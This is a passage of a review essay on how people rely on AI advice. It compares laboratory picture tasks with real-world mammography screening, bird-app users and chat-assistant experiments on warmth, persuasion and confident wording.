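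They suggest that people can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but can make a decision while ignoring it. In a smaller study that fits this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as had most of the people predicting the AI's answer. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay closer attention.

This result is a reason to be cautious about the task in which Casolin and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's label, and about using trust ratings to choose between displays. It is not a reason to discard RAIR or RSR, because sorting birds with an AI's advice is already a decision task.

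The experiment also can't show that decisions in picture tasks resemble decisions at work. Buçinca and colleagues call their decision task the "actual" one, but it was an online picture task too, and a mistake about the fat on a plate had no consequences. If attention explains the reversal, the same problem could affect any experiment that makes people examine advice more closely than they would at work, for instance by asking for a confidence rating after every picture. Boredom and low pay could make people examine advice less closely.

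### What radiologists did with 2,233 warnings

Records from routine practice avoid these problems but have others. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women who attended breast screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall her for further tests. The radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI, and at least one of the two used it for 260,739 women.

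The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, so she could see the tag before looking at the images. For the most suspicious examinations, it showed a warning only after she had judged the images unsuspicious, and she could then change her mind. The tags therefore resemble a concurrent design, and the warnings resemble the face-matching condition in which people saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own.

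| | Warnings | "Normal" tags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examinations that received this advice | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Radiologists sided with suspicion | 1,077 accepted the warning | 8,032 went to a consensus conference |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 | 20 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. With AI, radiologists also recalled slightly fewer women, though that difference could be due to chance. The adjustment matters because the study did not assign examinations at random. The research team also included staff of Vara, which makes the software. Still, the study is good evidence that AI advice can help professionals in routine use.

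Judging how appropriately radiologists relied on the AI is much harder. Since each warning followed an initial disagreement, the 48% that radiologists accepted is roughly a switch rate. Calculating RAIR and RSR also requires knowing which of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. Women usually had no further tests after a radiologist rejected a warning, so any missed cancer may take years to appear. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for these cancers after two to three years.

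If every accepted warning that didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis was false, the two scores would depend on the unknown number of cancers among the rejected warnings.

| Cancers among the 1,156 rejected warnings | RAIR | RSR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 219 (as common as among accepted warnings) | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The records could be the same whether radiologists accepted every useful warning or rejected half of them. The assumption behind the table is also doubtful, because 536 of the accepted warnings ended without a recall, so those women had no further tests either.

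The calculation is impossible for the "normal" tags. Radiologists could see the tags before giving any answer, so their agreement with a tag is as ambiguous as in any concurrent design. Nobody knows how many cancers both they and the AI missed.

The software also tagged examinations that radiologists read without it, so the two groups can be compared. Among examinations tagged "normal", about 5.1% of those read without the software went to a consensus conference, compared with 5.2% of those read with it, so the tags didn't noticeably discourage radiologists from raising a suspicion. But radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 of these examinations without the software and only 20 among 154,891 with it. At the rate without the software, they would have found about 36 in the second group.

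This would be expected if a reassuring tag made a few cancers easier to overlook, as seemed to happen with unmarked cancers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The evidence is weak because the counts are small and unadjusted. Some radiologists also saw the tags in the list before switching to other software. Any loss was small compared with the 204 cancers found after warnings.

### Rare warnings and real consequences

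The AI group's 110 radiologists each saw an average of about one warning a month over 20 months, while participants in the bird study by Casolin and colleagues saw five wrong labels in 15 minutes. Frequent mistakes remind people that the AI is fallible and give them practice at catching its errors, so experiments may overestimate how well people catch mistakes that come months apart. Cancer was also much more common in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, where it was present in half the cases, than among the German women, of whom only about 6 in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found. The radiologists in the experiment read with much more suspicion than the original readers had.

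Mistakes also have different kinds of consequences in the laboratory and the clinic. A participant who switches to the wrong label for a sparrow gets an answer wrong. When a German radiologist accepted a false warning, the case went to colleagues, who could still decide against a recall, whereas a cancer she dismissed might go untreated. It was therefore sensible for her to accept warnings she thought were probably false, and counting every such acceptance as over-reliance would treat reasonable caution as an error.

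Fear of legal liability could have a similar effect. A radiologist who dismisses a warning leaves a record that could look bad if the patient is later found to have cancer. To protect herself, the radiologist might accept more warnings, which would raise her RAIR and lower her RSR without any change in her judgement. In a different workplace, she might reject advice because she wants to look independent, as the workers did when an evaluator could see their reliance on AI. An experiment in which people lose a few pence for a mistake can't show which pressure is stronger in a hospital.

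### How birdwatchers use Merlin

Bird identification is one of the few tasks that researchers have studied both in experiments and among people who use an AI for their own purposes. According to *Help Me Help the AI*, researchers have developed and tested many of their explanation methods on the CUB bird photographs. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, an app that suggests species for a photograph or sound recording. Most trusted the app and estimated that it was right nine or ten times out of ten, but they didn't automatically accept its answers.

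Some users of a bird-identification app checked its answers by comparing their own photographs with the app's reference photographs of the species it had named, looking at details such as the shape of the bill. Others considered whether the species was common in the area, tried to see a bird that the app had identified by sound, or asked more experienced birders. One user was more sceptical when the bird was a female sparrow or warbler, because small brown birds are hard to tell apart. A few accepted only answers they could confirm.

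Much of this evidence is missing from a picture task, where participants usually see one photograph and can't ask anyone. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well people can catch an AI's mistakes when they have other information. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how people at work may have information that the model never received, such as a doctor with new test results or a social worker who has heard details by telephone. This advantage is smaller if the AI has the information too. Merlin, for example, can use location and season as well as the photograph, so a user who checks whether a species is common nearby may be repeating a check the app has already made.

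Comparing a photograph only with the species Merlin has named can also mislead users. If Merlin names the wrong species, its pictures of that species may look enough like the photograph to convince users that the answer is right, as similar images seemed to do in the bird experiments.

Three users with little knowledge of birds said they couldn't judge how accurate the app was. One told Kim and colleagues, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes". These users resemble the novices who took part in most of the experiments, except that no researcher tells them afterwards how many answers they got right.

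The interviews also suggest that higher stakes don't simply reduce people's reliance on AI. Kim and colleagues asked users to imagine a vet needing to identify a sick bird before treating it. Some would have tried Merlin and checked its answer carefully. Others doubted that it could recognise a sick or very young bird, which might look unlike the photographs it was trained on. In an imaginary game show with money at stake, several would have chosen Merlin if they had little time, but a field guide or other birders if they had more.

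These accounts came from only 20 people, all current users of the app, who described what they did or would do. People who had stopped using it might have described different habits. People may also be more likely to remember the times they checked than the times they didn't.

### Choosing when to ask

Most experiments show everyone the AI's advice, but outside the laboratory people often decide whether to look. The Merlin users described no occasion when they chose not to use the app, which is free and takes little effort. Participants in one of the face-matching experiments usually left the AI's advice hidden when they had the choice.

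The German radiologists chose which software to use partly for convenience. Some read all the examinations tagged "normal" with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI software had no synchronised zoom for part of the study, and displaying colleagues' marks at a consensus conference was easier if everyone had used the same program. These choices left more cancers among the examinations read without AI, so Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis.

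An experimenter can measure how people respond to advice they see, but an employer also needs to know how often they will see it and on which cases. Someone with an excellent RAIR in the laboratory will get no help from an AI on difficult cases at work if she closes it before reading them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Workplace decisions can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. Guerdan and colleagues point out that models often predict a substitute for what people care about, because the substitute is easier to record. A health service might want to know how much care patients need but train its model on how much their care cost. A doctor might rightly overrule a low score because her patient is seriously ill but has had little treatment, yet a researcher who scored her decision against costs would record under-reliance.

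Even a good measure of the outcome may be available only for the action that someone took. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, and nobody immediately learned whether the warnings that the German radiologists dismissed were correct. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on human-AI decisions and found that only a small fraction examined problems of this kind. Image-classification tasks avoid these problems by design, which makes scores easy to calculate but omits a difficulty that people routinely face when they use AI at work.

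Reliance on AI advice may also change with long use. Eisemann and colleagues describe their data as coming from a learning phase, and expect that radiologists might interact with the AI differently once they know it better. The software also received three updates to its AI models during the study, so what radiologists learned from one version may have applied only partly to the next.

Years of use could also erode the skill people need to check an AI. Evidence of lasting harm to doctors' performance is still limited, as Sánchez's review concluded. Vicente and Matute found inherited errors in a single session, which is little evidence of what happens to a radiologist over ten years. Testing radiologists without AI at regular intervals would reveal a decline, but researchers would need a comparison group to tell whether AI use caused it.

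### When the AI is almost always right

The AIs in image-classification tasks have typically been right 58% to 80% of the time. When the AI is more accurate, people respond to it differently and the scores are harder to interpret.

Suppose the sparrow participant from the 100-trial example, who classifies 70 photographs correctly on her own, gets a new AI that is right on 98. They disagree on 30 photographs, and the AI is right on 29 of these. If her RAIR and RSR stay at 0.60, she will finish with about 87 right answers. That is 11 fewer than if she had copied every label, whereas with the old AI the difference was only one.

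Better judgement would hardly help her beat the new AI. Even with a $d'$ of 2, about four times what she has now, and the best possible criterion, she would catch only a quarter of the mistakes she could correct. She would be more accurate than the AI by about one photograph in 700. If all mistakes were equally bad, she should follow the AI. The reason to keep checking would be that some mistakes are much worse than others, which a count of right answers doesn't measure.

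Measuring over-reliance would also take far longer. In this example, the AI is wrong and her first answer is right on only one photograph in every 100, so ten chances to observe over-reliance would require 1,000 photographs. Researchers can shorten the session by adding AI mistakes, as Taib and colleagues did, but participants then see a less reliable AI than the one they would use at work.

The ear clinicians, and the Paderborn participants during the AI's better phases, were close to this situation and would also have done better by copying the AI's answers. When an AI is very accurate, under-reliance is likely to cause more wrong answers than over-reliance, even if over-reliance causes the most serious ones.

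An AI that is accurate on most pictures may still be poor at telling similar classes apart. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested models that can discuss pictures in ordinary language. Their benchmark has about a million questions on 280,000 images of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and other subjects. These models did worse than specialised ones and recognised some classes much more reliably than others. New models appear quickly, so the gap may not last. For now, someone who asks a general chat assistant about a sparrow may get worse advice than the bird-identification app Merlin would give, even though the assistant seems knowledgeable about other subjects.

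Yu and colleagues also found that misleading language could override what was in the picture. If a birdwatcher writes "I think this is a Savannah sparrow" and asks a chat assistant to check, her guess may change its answer, and its agreement would then partly reflect her own opinion. A classifier such as the one in the sparrow study doesn't have this problem. In a sequential experiment, the AI isn't given the participant's first answer, so its agreement is real evidence that the answer is right.

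### Chat assistants that argue and encourage

A chat assistant gives reasons, answers follow-up questions and often adopts a warm tone. Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether a warm tone makes people rely more on the assistant.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each and was right on three of the six. For half the participants, it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. The others got the same information in a neutral tone. Everyone could search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

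Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = .030). The estimated effect was almost as large when the answer was right, but could have been due to chance (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people readier to agree without improving their judgement. Mishra and colleagues found much the same when they gave people more information about used cars. The evidence for warmth is weaker than theirs, because its effect on agreement wasn't significant when Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together (p = .077).

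Warmth didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who agreed with the warm chatbot may otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Participants didn't answer before seeing the chatbot's suggestion, so those who agreed with it also include people who would have made the same mistake without it. This may have been common, because the researchers took the wrong suggestions from misleading answers that often appeared in web searches.

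Being able to check the chatbot's answers didn't eliminate over-reliance. Of the 199 people, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Whether they checked depended much more on the person than on the question, and they were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools did. Because people chose what to consult, this correlation is only weak evidence that a second AI helped them.

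The same researchers' other experiment involved a decision with no right answer. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for risks and decided whether to approve it. They decided again after talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained its points through their job or hobbies.

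Of the people who first approved the budget, 54% to 60%, depending on the group, rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approving it. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably affected these decisions. With only one of the two traits, the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100 less than it did with neither. With both, it lowered confidence about as much as with neither.

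These switches aren't over-reliance, because neither the experts nor the assistant was right or wrong. They also may not show a special influence of AI, because the assistant spoke last, the experts had no chance to reply, and there was no comparison group that read the same arguments from a person or simply decided twice. The result still shows that people may change their minds readily when an AI argues with them about something they know little about.

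The two experiments had different results for warmth, but the results conflict less than they seem to. In the first, people could be unsure about a fact and accept a friendly answer. In the second, the same arguments persuaded more than half of the approvers even in a neutral tone, so warmth may have had less room to increase approval. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that participants felt little uncertainty because a wrong decision about an imaginary city had no consequences for them.

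People's reliance on an answer seems to depend more on how certain it sounds than on how friendly it is. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints the results. People relied on 83% to 90% of answers with strongly confident wording, 50% to 60% with moderate wording and 6% to 15% with weak wording, depending on the subject.

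The differences in Rel-A.I. are much larger than those in the study by Morrison and colleagues, where confident wording in explanations had no detectable effect on reliance. Participants in Morrison's study could compare a photograph of a bird with a label, while those in Rel-A.I. had almost nothing to judge except the wording. Tone probably matters most when people have no other way to judge an answer, which is often the case with a chat assistant.

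Wang and Hu examined whether language models could replace people in such experiments, which would make it cheap to test many conditions. In the more carefully controlled of their two tests, even the closest model's reliance rates differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points, so measuring how people rely on chat assistants still requires human participants.

### Direction and size

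A laboratory result can predict whether a change will make people rely on AI more or less outside the laboratory. Predicting how much their reliance will change is much harder.

The German warnings allow a rough test of how closely laboratory rates match those in practice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. If between 9% and 19% of the German warnings were right, as in the calculation above, radiologists would accept 21% to 23% of them at those rates. They accepted 48%, about twice the predicted share, probably in part because accepting a warning only meant asking colleagues to look again.

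| Result from picture tasks | Closest evidence from elsewhere | Direction | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People accept some wrong advice that they could have checked | Chatbot users with web search | The same | Not comparable, since nobody gave a first answer |
| People follow confident advice more | Wording in Rel-A.I. | The same | Much larger than for the wording of bird explanations |
| A display that makes people accept more right advice can also make them accept more wrong advice | Warm chatbot | Probably the same | Uncertain |
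| Readers overlook more cancers that the AI has not marked | German "normal" tags | Possibly the same | Unknown, because missed cancers may not have appeared yet |
| Trust and reliance can differ | Merlin users who trust the app but check its answers | The same | Not measured |

The results that keep the same direction outside the laboratory mostly concern how people respond to cues about the AI when they can't be sure of the answer themselves. Those cues are present in a bird-classification task, a screening programme and a conversation. The size of the response depends on how accurate the AI is, what else people know and how serious a mistake would be, all of which vary between settings.

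Other results from picture tasks have not been tested in a comparable way. The German software waited for the radiologist's judgement before showing a warning, but no group saw the warnings from the start, so the programme can't show whether answering first protects anyone. It also didn't compare explanations. But once the rejected warnings have been followed up, researchers will be able to calculate RAIR and RSR for the warnings and see whether radiologists in routine practice were better at telling right advice from wrong than people sorting pictures in an experiment.
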